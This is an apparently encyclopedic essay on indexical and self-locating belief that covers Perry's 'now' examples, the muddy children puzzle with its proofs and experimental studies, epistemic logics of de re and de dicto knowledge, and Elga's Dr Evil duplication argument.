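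To follow such an instruction, a hearer has to connect the description with whatever guides his own movements. In Robbie, the connection is the label "R", which his builders attached to the right machine. People can find out that they own the blue car or ate the fish, and can be wrong about it, so it is natural to call the connection a belief. The hearer doesn't have to put it into words. Calado Barbosa and Perini-Santos (2022) argue in *For Their Eyes Only* that being disposed to act is different from being disposed to say "I", and that people mostly explain themselves in the first person when they have to coordinate with others. François can get under the table in silence, but if the woman he is dining with asks what he is doing, he will say, "I'm at a window table, and so are you."

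A person can also do what an instruction requires without believing that it is for him, as the patients did when they left their water alone as a precaution. Or he can help someone else follow an instruction without taking it as his own. Anais hears the manager, sees that François hasn't moved and shouts at him to get down. She and François both want him under the table and both act on the announcement, but only François is doing what the manager told him to do.

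## The professor who knows when the meeting is but not that it is now

The manager who told people to get under the window tables wanted them to do it straight away, but many instructions are for later. A hearer can then know that he belongs to the addressed class and still do nothing, because he doesn't realise that the time has come. Perry gives the example of a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting. He correctly believes that it starts at noon, yet at noon he is sitting motionless in his office. Then he suddenly gets up and goes. He has believed all morning that the meeting starts at noon, so that belief can't explain why he moves when he does. He moves because he has come to believe that it starts now.

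On his way out, the professor might tell a colleague, "The meeting starts at noon", and she would accept this as his reason for leaving only because she assumes he knows it is noon. Perry points out that if the professor thought it was five in the afternoon, he wouldn't give that reason unless he expected the meeting to still be going on.

Suppose the department's secretary has sent round a note that reads "Members are to assemble at noon", and the professor knows he is a member. His reasoning is longer than that of the visitor on floor six:

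1. Members are to assemble at noon.
2. I am a member.
3. So I am to assemble at noon.
4. It is noon now.
5. So I am to go now.

The professor could have reached line three at breakfast. Line four, "It is noon now", is harder to acquire than his belief that he is a member, because it is true only briefly. The shopper with the torn sack lacked a true belief from his first lap, and anyone could have corrected him at any point. At eleven o'clock the professor's beliefs need no correction, because "It is noon now" is still false. He has to acquire that belief at noon and give it up soon afterwards.

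Perry describes how the professor's belief state normally changes as time passes, from one he would voice as "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting is beginning" and then "The meeting has begun". He believes throughout of noon that it is when the meeting begins, but he should prepare in the first state, move in the second and apologize in the third. Rip Van Winkle's belief states failed to change in this way during his twenty years asleep, so he woke still thinking he was a young man.

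Having the right sentence in front of him wouldn't help either. Perry imagines that the professor studies indexicals and has written "My meeting starts now" on his blackboard. For hours the professor has believed that what this sentence expresses is true for him at noon. When noon arrives, he holds that belief at the time it is about, but this gives him no reason to move. Adding "At noon, it is noon" doesn't help, since he also believed that at breakfast.

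### What Perry meant by "essential"

In his 2022 restatement, Perry says that many readers wrongly took him to be claiming that we have a mental "now" or a mental "I". He also explains what he meant by calling the word "now" essential.

In the new example, Jane is in her office with Fred shortly before noon on a Wednesday. Fred asks when the Promotion Committee meets, and she says noon. Then she glances at her watch, sees to her surprise that noon is seconds away, and dashes off, telling him that the meeting starts now. Both remarks refer to the same time, but Fred can infer from the first only that she will leave at some point that day. She has to say "now" for him to infer that she is leaving at once and understand why.

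Castañeda had used the term differently, for words that we can't define using others. "Here" doesn't quite qualify, because we can define it as "where I am now". Perry says that Jane, like any animal that perceives, gets information about what is happening around her at that time, and doesn't need an inner word to mark the information as present.

On this reading, Perry's claim is very hard to deny, but it is mostly about what Fred needs to hear. Readers who took Perry to be claiming more had some excuse, since the 1979 paper also says that beliefs about what time it is seem essentially indexical. Whether Jane could leave on time without any such belief is a further question.

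### Why "now" may be essential even if "I" is not

Most philosophers on both sides have argued about "I" and assumed that the result would carry over to "now". Morgan thinks this is a mistake. Whether an explanation of action needs "I" is an open question, in his view, but it clearly needs "now". He keeps the first premise of Bermúdez's argument, that an explanation fails if someone could have every attitude it cites and not act, and rewrites the other two for time:

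1. Someone who has every attitude in an explanation without "now" won't act if she believes that the time it mentions isn't now.
2. For any explanation without "now", someone could have all the attitudes it cites and believe this.

Explanations without "now" are therefore always incomplete.

One of the sceptics' two replies to Bermúdez's version was to point to explanations that don't mention the agent, such as that Herman closed the door so that Nora would be safe. The equivalent for time would be a desire that isn't about the present. But if a man wants at three o'clock to go to a meeting at four, that doesn't explain why he goes to one at three, and neither does wanting to go to a meeting no matter when, since he could just as well go at five. Morgan adds that an agent with only this second sort of desire wouldn't do well, because most things worth doing at some times are bad to do at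 others.

The other way out uses the private names that Ruth Millikan describes. A name like this is directly linked to its owner's movements and always refers to her, so it needn't be an indexical. Morgan argues that "now" can't work like this. If a woman uses the same mental item at three and at eight, it must refer to three o'clock the first time and eight o'clock the second, which makes it an indexical. If she uses a new one each time, none lasts long enough to have a stable link to her movements, and it is a mystery how each one refers to its own moment.

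Cappelen and Dever's complaint about Bermúdez's first premise applies to this argument too, but Morgan's 2023 version avoids it. Morgan proposed that an explanation of an action must always include why this person acted and others didn't, and why she acted at that time.

Ofra Magidor's example shows how the question of who acts can be answered without "I". Ofra intends that Oxfam receive a donation, and she reaches into her pocket for a banknote. Her intention doesn't refer to her, but it is hers, and a person's intentions can lead only to her own actions. If she persuades Herman to donate instead, he acts on an intention he formed himself, and she has still acted by persuading him.

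The question about time has no answer of this kind. Morgan imagines doing his physiotherapy exercises at 12.03. His intending at 12.03 to do them doesn't explain the timing, because he may have had that intention since nine. An intention to do them at some time or other doesn't explain it either, and an intention to do them at 12.03 will get him started only if he knows that it is 12.03. An agent exists at many times, so he has to settle when to act, but he never has to settle which agent to act as.

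Morgan allows that the time of an intention would explain the time of the action if intentions lasted only a moment and took effect at once. A sceptic can use this concession to challenge the thesis, which is about every possible action. We can imagine a simple creature that eats the instant it intends to eat and never makes plans. Morgan could reply that the creature intends to eat now, though it isn't obvious that we have to describe its intention that way. But such a creature couldn't follow the secretary's note. If it read the note at nine, it would either go to the meeting room at nine or not go at all. To follow an instruction given in advance, the recipient must hold an intention without acting on it immediately, and something must later prompt the recipient to act.

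### Whether abilities can select the moment

Cappelen and Dever's action inventory, the range of things an agent can do, explains why François is the one who gets under his table, but not why the professor sets off at noon, since he can walk down the hall just as well at eleven. If he needed only an intention that matched his abilities in order to act, he would set off as soon as he had read the note.

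We cannot avoid the need for the professor to register what time it is by building the time into the action, as we built the agent into the intention to switch off the lamp. Nobody can arrive at noon by walking in at eleven, so "arriving at noon" would enter his inventory only when noon was near. But his legs and the hall are the same all morning, so the new entry can make a difference to him only if something in him registers the time.

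Occasionally, people act on time only because they can't act earlier. Suppose the meeting room stays locked until the meeting starts at noon, and one member keeps pushing on the door from nine o'clock. He gets in exactly on time without thinking about the hour. Cappelen and Dever describe a similar agent, a demigod called Semiramis, who can put a beer on the table just by intending it but can't do the same with a biscuit on the sideboard. She doesn't keep track of her powers, so she intends whatever she likes, and some of it happens. Acting this way would make someone punctual only if they couldn't act too early, and most rooms are open before the meeting.

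### Prosser's regress

In *Why are indexicals essential?*, Simon Prosser approaches the problem by considering what an agent must represent to move. He imagines a creature that lives on a line and eats objects of a certain kind, perhaps by shooting out its tongue when one is a metre away. Any other creature that wanted to react at the same moment would normally have to detect where both the first creature and the food are. The first creature needs to detect only its distance from the food, which it could work out from the time an echo takes to return.

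Prosser calls a representation like this first-person redundant. It is about a relation between the thinker and something else, but the thinker can use it without representing himself. People rely on such representations constantly. They can see a cup to their left without having to work out their own position and compare it with the cup's, and remember an event as recent without having to work out today's date.

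Now suppose that Smith wants to pick up a cup. The regress goes as follows:

1. To pick up the cup, Smith must represent how he is related to it.
2. Suppose he represents this only in a way that anybody could, as "The cup is to Smith's left".
3. He is then in the same position as anyone else who wants Smith to pick up the cup, and must first get Smith to move.
4. To get Smith to move, he must represent how he is related to Smith.
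5. If he represents that only in a way that anybody could, he must again find a way to get Smith to move, and so on.

Smith will reach the cup only if the series ends in a first-person redundant representation, such as "The cup is to the left". Lewis's two gods know every fact of the sort in line two, but Prosser thinks they lack a first-person redundant representation.

If the argument is sound, a special kind of mental state is necessary for a large class of ordinary human actions. Prosser leaves open whether a god might act just by specifying how the world should be. He also agrees with Cappelen and Dever that being indexical isn't what makes these states essential, since "left" and "near" aren't indexicals. And the argument doesn't show that Smith needs the belief "I am Smith". Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, has all the first-person redundant representations he needs to take a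 book off the shelf, but he doesn't know that the notice about Lingens is for him.

The fourth step is open to doubt. Robbie the robot finds "R" on his map, and his program turns his wheels. He doesn't need a further representation of how he is related to R, because his program is wired to his wheels. Like Cappelen and Dever's baseball player, he can stand in the right relation without representing it. Prosser's best answer is that if someone tries to move one object and a different one moves, he was wrong about how he was related to them, and he can be wrong only if he represented that relation. That seems fair for a person who chooses which hand to reach with, but when a robot moves the wrong object, the cause may simply be a wiring fault.

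A fixed wire can't identify the present time the way it can identify a machine. Robbie's builders attach the label "R" to one machine, and the label stays correct as long as the machine lasts. If they attached the label "noon" to the present, it would be wrong a minute later. To act at noon, an agent needs a part that changes as time passes.

### An alarm in place of a belief

The sceptic's best reply is that this part doesn't have to be a belief, since an alarm clock keeps track of the time without believing anything. The sceptic can use the same example to answer Morgan, who asks how the unconscious systems that control our movements could learn to send us to a meeting at three o'clock on one particular day, when that moment happens only once. They wouldn't have to learn that, because they could learn to respond to the sound of a bell, which we hear many times.

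Ismail, in *Now*, gives a precise model of an agent like this. Its beliefs contain no "now", and each is about a labelled moment, such as t1 or t2. On a lower level, a pointer marks one of these moments as current. The agent also has standing instructions of the form "Whenever this is so, do that", such as "Whenever the fire alarm sounds, leave the building". It carries out an instruction when it believes the condition holds at the moment the pointer marks. We can give it the instruction "Whenever the clock reads 12:00, go to the meeting".

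| Pointer | Relevant belief | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | The clock reads 11:59 at t1 | Stays |
| t2 | The clock reads 12:00 at t2 | Goes |
| Stuck at t1 | The clock reads 12:00 at t2 | Stays |

In the last row, which adds a fault to Ismail's model, the agent is like the professor with the sentence on his blackboard in that it has the right belief about the right moment and does nothing. The pointer therefore prompts the agent to act, as "It is noon now" did for the professor, though it isn't one of the agent's beliefs. Ismail concludes that rational action requires something indexical, but that we can put it in the link between belief and action. On this view, noticing that time has passed is more like perceiving than reasoning.

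This partly supports the sceptic, because the agent acts on time without a belief about the present. But an explanation that left out the pointer would be incomplete, much as Morgan said. The remaining dispute is whether the pointer counts as an attitude.

Real people may be somewhere in between. In *Now-thoughts*, Romdenh-Romluc (2021) tentatively suggests that many thoughts we voice with "now" only register that something is happening, without picking out a time. The "it" in "It's raining" doesn't refer to an object, and similarly a woman who feels warmth on her skin and says "Now the sun is shining" may just be registering sunshine. A man who hears a bell may likewise register ringing without thinking of this moment as one among others. He would then act on a thought about the present, but a much simpler one than "It is noon now".

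Whether the professor is still following the note depends on how the alarm gets him to the meeting. If it starts a motor that wheels his chair into the room, he has assembled with the others but hasn't done anything. Suppose instead that years of training make him walk to the room whenever the bell rings. He walks there himself, and if he wants to attend, it is natural to say that he acts. But one day the bell rings at 11.40 by mistake, and he passes a correct clock. If he carries on into the empty room, he was responding to the bell, but if he turns back, he was following the note, and he turned back because he believed it wasn't yet noon.

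He could also have set the alarm himself because of the note. If so, he was already following the note when he set the alarm, and he didn't need to know the time then, as long as noon hadn't passed. He chose the alarm as his way of being punctual, so he is still carrying out the instruction when he gets up at the sound without thinking about the hour.

The secretary could instead write "Members are to assemble when the bell rings". Members would then need no belief about the hour, but they would still have to be sensitive to whether the bell was ringing now, because remembering that it rang yesterday gives a member no reason to get up.

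## Muddy children who work out that they belong to the class

Members of a department can learn from a bell when to get up, but only if they already know that they are members. In the muddy children puzzle, the children all know when to act but not which of them should, and they find out by watching one another.

A father calls his children in from playing outside. Each child can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads but can't see their own. The father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks those who know they are muddy to step forward.

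*History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) reports an older relative of the puzzle, a pinching game described in a note in an 1823 edition of Rabelais. Two players secretly blacken their fingers with burnt cork, and their victims laugh, each thinking the joke is on somebody else. In 1942 Maurice Kraitchik published a version in which three philosophers wake from a nap with painted faces and laugh at each other, until one of them realises his own face must be painted. Van Ditmarsch asks why the other two, who are just as clever, don't realise it too. In the muddy children puzzle, the father's repeated request removes this oddity because all the children have to answer at the same moments.

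The father wants the muddy children to come forward, but he asks only those who *know* they are muddy. If he had said "Muddy children, step forward", an unsure child would have had to weigh the risks, like the patients with their glasses of water. Under his actual request, an unsure child can stay where she is. The class he addresses may be empty at first, and a muddy child joins it by working out that she is muddy.

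### Three children, two of them muddy

Suppose that Anne and Bill are muddy and Cath is clean.

| Child | What the child sees | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne (muddy) | Bill muddy, Cath clean | Stays: one or two children may be muddy | Steps forward |
| Bill (muddy) | Anne muddy, Cath clean | Stays, for the same reason | Steps forward |
| Cath (clean) | Anne and Bill muddy | Stays: two or three children may be muddy | Stays |

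Between the two requests, Anne reasons like this. "Suppose I am clean. Then Bill saw two clean faces. He had just heard that at least one of us is muddy, so he would have known he was muddy and stepped forward. He didn't, so I am muddy." Bill reasons about Anne in the same way. When they both step forward, Cath can tell that she is clean, because if she had been muddy too, they would have needed a third request.

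We can also follow the reasoning by counting possibilities. There are eight ways for three children to be muddy or clean. The father's statement rules out the one in which nobody is muddy. Nobody steps forward, which rules out the three in which exactly one child is muddy. Anne could see Bill's mud and Cath's clean face, so she knew that either Bill alone was muddy or she was muddy too. Only the second possibility remains, so she can conclude that she is muddy. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) represents the children's staying put as a second public announcement, namely that none of them knows whether he or she is muddy.

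### The proof for any number of children

Let k be the number of muddy children. We want to prove that all k muddy children step forward at the kth request, and that nobody steps forward before it. Clean children never step forward, because they can't know they are muddy when they aren't.

1. If k is 1, the muddy child sees no mud. She knows that somebody is muddy, so she steps forward at the first request.
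2. Now assume that the claim is true for some number k, and suppose that k + 1 children are muddy. Each of them sees k muddy faces, so each knows that the total is either k or k + 1.
3. If the total were k, nobody would step forward before request k. So when the father makes that request, a muddy child has seen nothing that rules out either total. She stays where she is, and so do the others.
4. But if the total were k, all k of them would have stepped forward at request k. Since nobody did, the total must be k + 1. Each muddy child concludes that she is one of them and steps forward at request k + 1.

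The claim is true for one muddy child, so it is true for two, then for three, and so on. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) quotes a similar proof from Jon Barwise. If the father asks the children who know *whether* they are muddy to step forward, the clean children also do so, one request after the muddy ones.

### What the proof takes for granted

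The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The father tells the truth, and every child hears him.
- Every child sees every face but her own.
- The children reason perfectly, and quickly enough to finish between requests.
- A child who knows that she is muddy steps forward, and no other child does.
- The children answer simultaneously, and all of them see who steps forward.
- All of this is common knowledge. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

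Anne needs the last assumption because she draws a conclusion from what Bill did, so she has to trust his reasoning. If Cath were muddy too, Anne would also have to trust that Bill trusts Cath's reasoning.

One child's mistake can mislead others who reason perfectly. In one of van Ditmarsch's examples, only Anne is muddy, but she wrongly fails to step forward at the first request. Bill and Cath each see one muddy child who hasn't moved, so each concludes "I am muddy", and both step forward at the second request. In another example, Anne and Bill are muddy, and Anne wrongly steps forward at the first request. Bill then believes that he is clean. Cath can see two muddy faces, so she knows that Anne has made a mistake, because no child could have known yet whether they were muddy.

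A child can answer correctly without helping the others work out whether they are muddy. Suppose the father empties a bucket of water over Anne, then asks the children who know whether they are muddy to step forward. Anne steps forward at once because she now knows that she is clean. Bill, who is still muddy, can't tell whether she would have stepped forward without the bucket, so he never finds out that he is muddy.

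The assumption that children who know they are muddy will step forward is also strong, since people who know a request includes them often leave it to somebody else.

### Why the father has to say what everyone can see

When Anne and Bill are both muddy, none of the three children would ever step forward unless the father said that somebody was muddy, even though they can all see this already.

Halpern and Moses prove this by another induction. If no children are muddy, nobody steps forward, because nobody can know something false. Now assume that nobody ever steps forward when k children are muddy, and suppose that k + 1 are. Each muddy child sees k muddy faces and nobody stepping forward, which is exactly what she would see if she were clean and the other k were muddy. She therefore cannot know that she is muddy, and she does not step forward, however often the father asks.

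To explain what the statement adds, let m be the fact that at least one child is muddy. Write Em for "everyone knows m", E²m for "everyone knows that everyone knows m", and so on. With Anne and Bill muddy, Em is true before the father speaks but E²m is false. Anne thinks she may be clean, and if she is, Bill sees no mud and doesn't know m. So Anne doesn't know that Bill knows m, and she can't use her argument about what Bill would have done.

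With all three children muddy, E²m is true, but E³m is false because Anne thinks she may be clean. If she were, Bill would think he might be clean too, and if both were clean, Cath would see no mud and so would not know m. With k muddy children, Eᵏ⁻¹m is true before the father speaks, but the children need Eᵏm to work out that they are muddy. His statement makes m common knowledge, which is enough for any k.

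*Muddy Waters* (van Ditmarsch 2025) explains the same change through the children's answers. Before the father speaks, it is common knowledge that no child knows whether she is muddy, so nobody learns anything when the others stay put. After he speaks, a child who saw no mud would step forward, so a child who stays put shows that she sees some. According to *Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle (work in progress)* (2023), if k children are muddy, then after k − 1 requests it is common knowledge that at least k are. A muddy child sees only k − 1 muddy children, so she can conclude that she is muddy too.

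### Whispering the same news

Suppose the father instead takes each child aside, without the others noticing, and whispers that at least one of them is muddy. Halpern and Moses point out that this wouldn't help at all when several children are muddy. Anne already knew what he whispered. She doesn't know that he has told Bill, so Bill's staying put still tells her nothing about her own face. (A whisper would help a child who was the only muddy one, since she could see no mud.)

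Van Ditmarsch describes a case halfway between the two. The father says publicly that he will give each child a private envelope with some true information about the mud, but he doesn't say when. All three envelopes arrive before his first request. If only Anne is muddy, she reads hers and steps forward. If Anne and Bill are both muddy, neither ever steps forward, since Anne can't rule out that Bill stayed put only because his envelope hadn't come, and vice versa.

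With two muddy children, whispering would work if the father also told Anne that he had told Bill, and told Bill that he had told Anne. Each would then know that the other knew m, and both would step forward at the second request. With three, he would also have to tell each child what he had told the others about one another, so it is much easier to say m once to the whole room.

### "Somebody made a mistake" and "you made a mistake"

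The father could also point at Anne and say "You are muddy", and she would not have to work it out. Logicians have developed formal languages that distinguish telling a group that somebody did something from telling them who did it.

*Dynamic Term-Modal Logic for Epistemic Social Network Dynamics (Extended Version)* (Occhipinti Liberman and Rendsvig, 2019) gives an example in which a company's server fails after two employees, b and c, tamper with it. Either b made a mistake, or c did, or the server failed by itself. Their boss, a, learns from the log that c made the mistake, then reveals what she knows a little at a time. In the formulas below, M(x) means "x made a mistake", Kₐ means "a knows that", and ∃x means "there is somebody, x, such that".

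| What the boss announces | Formula | What b and c know afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "I know that somebody made a mistake" | Kₐ∃x M(x) | Somebody made a mistake |
| "I know who made a mistake" | ∃x Kₐ M(x) | The boss knows who it was |
| "c made a mistake" | M(c) | It was c |

The first announcement is de dicto (about a statement). It means that somebody made a mistake in every situation the boss can't rule out, though not necessarily the same person in each. The second is de re (about a person), and means that the same person made the mistake in all of those situations. The formulas differ only in whether "there is somebody" comes inside or outside "a knows that". After the second announcement, b and c know that the boss could name the culprit, but they can't do so themselves.

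The original story doesn't include the third announcement. Instead, the boss says, "b, you are fired! c, you are promoted!" The culprit is the one promoted. Each employee knows what has happened to them, but neither learns who made the mistake.

The father also tells the children only that somebody is muddy, yet the muddy children can infer "I am muddy" from this. The employees can't do the same because neither can see whether the other made a mistake. If each could see the other's mistakes but not their own, c would see that b had made none and would know at once that she was the culprit.

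The logic uses the same formula for "You made a mistake", said to c, and "c made a mistake", said to b. It leaves out c's recognition that the boss is talking to her, which is the step where the patients on the ward got stuck. It can, however, represent hearers who don't know whom a name refers to. In a second example, two thieves are hiding in a building with hostages, and they call one valuable hostage "The Asset". If somebody publicly announces that The Asset has joined the gang, the thieves and hostages know who has joined. The policeman outside hears the same words but learns only that one of the hostages has joined. He can identify the new member once he hears The Asset's ordinary name.

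### What names leave out about "I"

In ordinary epistemic logic, the formula for "Anne knows that Anne is muddy" contains Anne's name twice, once for the knower and once for the muddy child. The logician supplies both names, and no separate formula expresses Anne's thought "I am muddy". This doesn't matter in the puzzle, because the children know who they are. Anne lacks only an ordinary fact about Anne's forehead, just as Martin lacked an ordinary fact about Martin's floor. But if Anne had forgotten her name, as Lingens had, the formula couldn't express what she was missing.

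Naumov and Ovchinnikova (2023), in *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting*, use a logic whose formulas describe a person in a world. "Is muddy" can be true of Anne and false of Cath in the same world. Arthur Prior called such logics egocentric. Three kinds of knowledge are then easy to define, where φ is any property:

- **K φ**: the knower herself has φ in every world she can't rule out.
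- **Rₙ φ** (de re): the person who actually bears the name n has φ in every such world.
- **Dₙ φ** (de dicto): in every such world, whoever bears the name n there has φ.

Naumov and Ovchinnikova mention an adopted child who doesn't know her birth name. Suppose it was Ann, and she reads "Ann must come to the desk". She can't rule out a world in which Ann is some other girl, who must come in her place. She knows de dicto that Ann must come, since in both worlds whoever is called Ann must come. But she doesn't know it de re, and she doesn't know that she herself must come, so she stays in her chair.

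De re knowledge provably can't be defined in terms of de dicto knowledge, even with an added operator, @ₙ, that means "it is true of n that". De dicto knowledge, however, can be defined in terms of de re knowledge. To know de dicto that Ann is muddy is to know, of any person at all, that this person lives in a world where the girl called Ann is muddy. Lewis did nearly the same thing when he treated ordinary beliefs as beliefs about what sort of world one lives in.

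This definition fails when the logic also includes names such as "my best friend", which refer to different people depending on who uses them. To restore the definition, Naumov and Ovchinnikova add a special name, "se", which works like "myself" and always refers to the person whose knowledge is being described.

Their logic still can't represent everyone who fails to recognise himself. If the name n refers to the knower, the definitions of Rₙ and K are equivalent. Anyone who knows de re that he is on floor six therefore counts as knowing it of himself, but the man watching himself on the corridor monitor knew it only de re. The same problem arises with Lewis's two gods. Each god has ruled out every world but his own, and in that world he lives on a particular mountain, so by the definition of K he knows which mountain is his. A person in this logic can be unsure only about which world is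 actual, so we would need Lewis's centred worlds to describe the gods.

### How many steps people manage

Experimenters have turned the puzzle into a game, usually with coloured hats or letters in place of mud. A player who sees no marked faces needs one step of reasoning to work out whether his own face is marked, and every marked face he sees adds another step. Roberto Weber (2001), in *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game*, used this to estimate how many steps people take. Lin (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, reports that about half of Weber's participants failed at two steps, although they were students at Caltech, where skill at logic puzzles is common.

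A player might fail because he can't do the reasoning or because he doesn't trust the other players to do it. To separate these explanations, Bayer and Renou had each of their 249 participants play with three computers, and told them that the computers always gave the logically correct answer (*Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, 2016). Participants saw the computers' red or white hats, knew that there was at least one red hat, and in each round could answer "red", "white" or "I cannot possibly know". Grehl and Tutić had 269 people play a similar game both with an algorithm and with one another (*Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, 2015). The table shows the percentage of games that participants solved.

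| Steps needed | Bayer and Renou, with computers | Grehl and Tutić, with an algorithm | Grehl and Tutić, with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 95 | 78 |
| 2 | 75 | 49 | 70 |
| 3 | 44 | 21 | 22 |
| 4 | 40 | 12 | 7 |

Practice may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Many of Bayer and Renou's participants did the whole series of puzzles twice, some of them with feedback, and they did better the second time even without feedback. Grehl and Tutić gave no feedback between rounds and tried to prevent learning.

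The studies also differ on whether players fail because they distrust one another. Bayer and Renou compared their results with an earlier experiment in which groups of people had solved only 40 per cent of two-step games and 19 per cent of three-step games, and concluded that many of those failures came from doubts about the other players. Grehl and Tutić found no sign of this. Their comparison is better because they had the same people play both versions, though they left out most of the games in which a marked player had visibly made a mistake. At two steps, their participants did better with people than with the algorithm, whereas distrust would have made them do worse.

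Grehl and Tutić also found that marked players did worse than unmarked players who needed the same number of steps. With the algorithm, 11 per cent of marked players solved the three-step games, against 32 per cent of unmarked players. An unmarked player learns his type when others announce theirs, while a marked player has to notice that the others have not announced theirs. Grehl and Tutić suggest that an announcement is more likely to make people ask how the others know. But Bayer and Renou found no such significant difference among participants who played only once.

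The 78 per cent for one-step games with people is oddly low, since those players could see that nobody else was marked. Twenty-four players in this position said they didn't know their type, apparently for fun. Of their 92 fellow players, 71 then wrongly announced that they were marked, as Bill and Cath did when Anne failed to step forward.

Lin had 118 people play in pairs, rewarding them for correctly claiming to be marked and penalising them for claiming it wrongly. When the other player was unmarked, over 80 per cent claimed in the first round. When the other player was marked, the right course was to wait one round and then claim if the other player had waited too. Of those who reached the second round, 60 per cent claimed. Other participants had to choose a complete plan before the game began. Of those who planned to wait in the first round, only 22 per cent planned to claim in the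 second.

The correct reasoning is the same whether players choose round by round or pick a plan in advance. Lin argues that they behave differently because they allow for a partner who chooses at random. Such a partner has an even chance of waiting in the first round if he chooses round by round, but he will nearly always wait if he picks one of six plans, because only one of them is to claim immediately. His waiting is therefore weaker evidence that he has seen a marked face when he picks a plan. This can't be the whole explanation, because for one set of rewards Lin's model predicted more claims from players who picked a plan, yet players still claimed more often when they chose round by round.

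## Dr Evil and a threat that may be aimed at him

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) describes a man who receives a threat and cannot find out whether it is aimed at him. His situation differs from that of a muddy child, who can find out whether she is muddy by watching the other children, since they can see her face.

Dr Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, preparing to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message that opens with "Dear Sir" and apologises for not using his name. The Force has just made a duplicate of Dr Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are exactly like Dr Evil's at every moment, so both men are reading the message. The Force will treat Dup well if he goes through the motions of deactivating the battlestation and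 surrendering within ten minutes, and will torture him if he doesn't. Dr Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

Both readers remember growing up as Dr Evil, and both believed they were him until the message arrived. Only Dup is in danger, so the membership belief a reader needs here is "I am Dup". The Force gains nothing if Dup gives in, because he can only switch off a replica. It wants Dr Evil, whom the threat isn't aimed at, to act as though it might be aimed at him.

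Before the message came, Dr Evil might have planned to ignore any such threat. He doesn't care what happens to duplicates, and if someone made one, he would stay certain that he was Dr Evil. The duplicate would be equally certain, but wrong. Once the message has come, Dr Evil might instead reason that he ought to be unsure whether he is Dr Evil or Dup, since both are in the state he is in now, and that his plans aren't worth the risk of torture. Elga thinks only the second way of reasoning is correct.

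### Why his memories don't help

Elga begins with a simpler case. O'Leary is locked in the boot of his car overnight. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but that gives him no reason to think it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

Dr Evil can still trust his memories as a record of Dr Evil's life. But both readers have those memories, so neither can use them to work out whether that life was his own. Elga compares this to the case of a person with a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She can be confident that somebody once held such a bear, and equally confident that she never did.

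If this is right, Dr Evil should be unsure who he is. Elga works out how unsure from a principle he calls Indifference: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres are in states that feel exactly the same. Dr Evil should therefore give a credence of one half to being Dup.

The principle applies only to people in the same world. Without that restriction, a reader would have to think himself as likely to be a lone brain in a vat, in some quite different world, as to be living roughly the life he seems to be living. Elga calls that absurd. But he accepts what the principle implies about a story of Hartry Field's, in which a maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that they are all running a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man is confident that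 many of these brains have experiences just like his, he should be confident that he is one of them.

### Deriving equal credence from a coin

Elga also argues for the principle. Researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps, as he knew they would, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake in states that feel the same. To find out how Al should divide his credence between being Al and being the duplicate, Elga adds a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and duplicate Al however it lands. Since the coin has no effect on the duplication, it shouldn't affect Al's opinion about who he is.

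Elga makes three claims about Al's credences when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should still be 10 per cent.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still be 10 per cent.

The second claim implies that "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". The third implies that "tails, and I am the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has a total probability of 90 per cent, each has 45 per cent. "Heads, and I am Al" has a ninth of that, or 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "heads, and I am the duplicate".

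| | I am Al | I am the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

Each column adds up to 50 per cent, as the principle requires.

Elga defends the third claim with a case he calls Coma. The researchers again toss the coin and duplicate Al, but they wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. They put the other man into a coma. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, which is the same information Al learns in the third claim. Elga argues that this man's credence in heads should be 10 per cent, because he knew the chance of heads before he went to sleep and has neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the toss.

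Al knew the night before that whoever woke would remember being Al and be tempted to announce with relief, "I made it!" This counts against the objection that the man who wakes should trust that memory and so be sure that the coin landed heads.

### How the stakes and the number of duplicates matter

Suppose torture is a loss of 100 to whoever suffers it, and the real Dr Evil loses C by giving up his plan. Dup loses nothing by surrendering. If there are n duplicates, all under the same threat, a reader who divides his credence equally among Dr Evil and the duplicates gives n/(n + 1) credence to being a duplicate.

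| C | Duplicates | Expected loss if he holds out | Expected loss if he surrenders | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 50 | 20 | Surrender |
| 300 | 1 | 50 | 150 | Hold out |
| 300 | 3 | 75 | 75 | Either |
| 300 | 9 | 90 | 30 | Surrender |

Dr Evil should surrender whenever 100n is greater than C, which is the same compliance threshold as in the hospital ward. As Elga describes him, he doesn't think his plans are worth the risk of torture, so he should surrender even if there is only one duplicate. A more fanatical villain would hold out if there were one duplicate but surrender if there were nine.

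The table assumes that the other reader's choice is independent of his own. But the other reader is his duplicate and will presumably decide as he does, so if he surrenders, he can expect the bomb to stay where it is, whichever man he is. If he would mind that even as Dup, and counts it against surrendering, then he loses C for certain by surrendering. With one duplicate, he should then surrender only if C is below 50, rather than below 100. He would still surrender in the first row.

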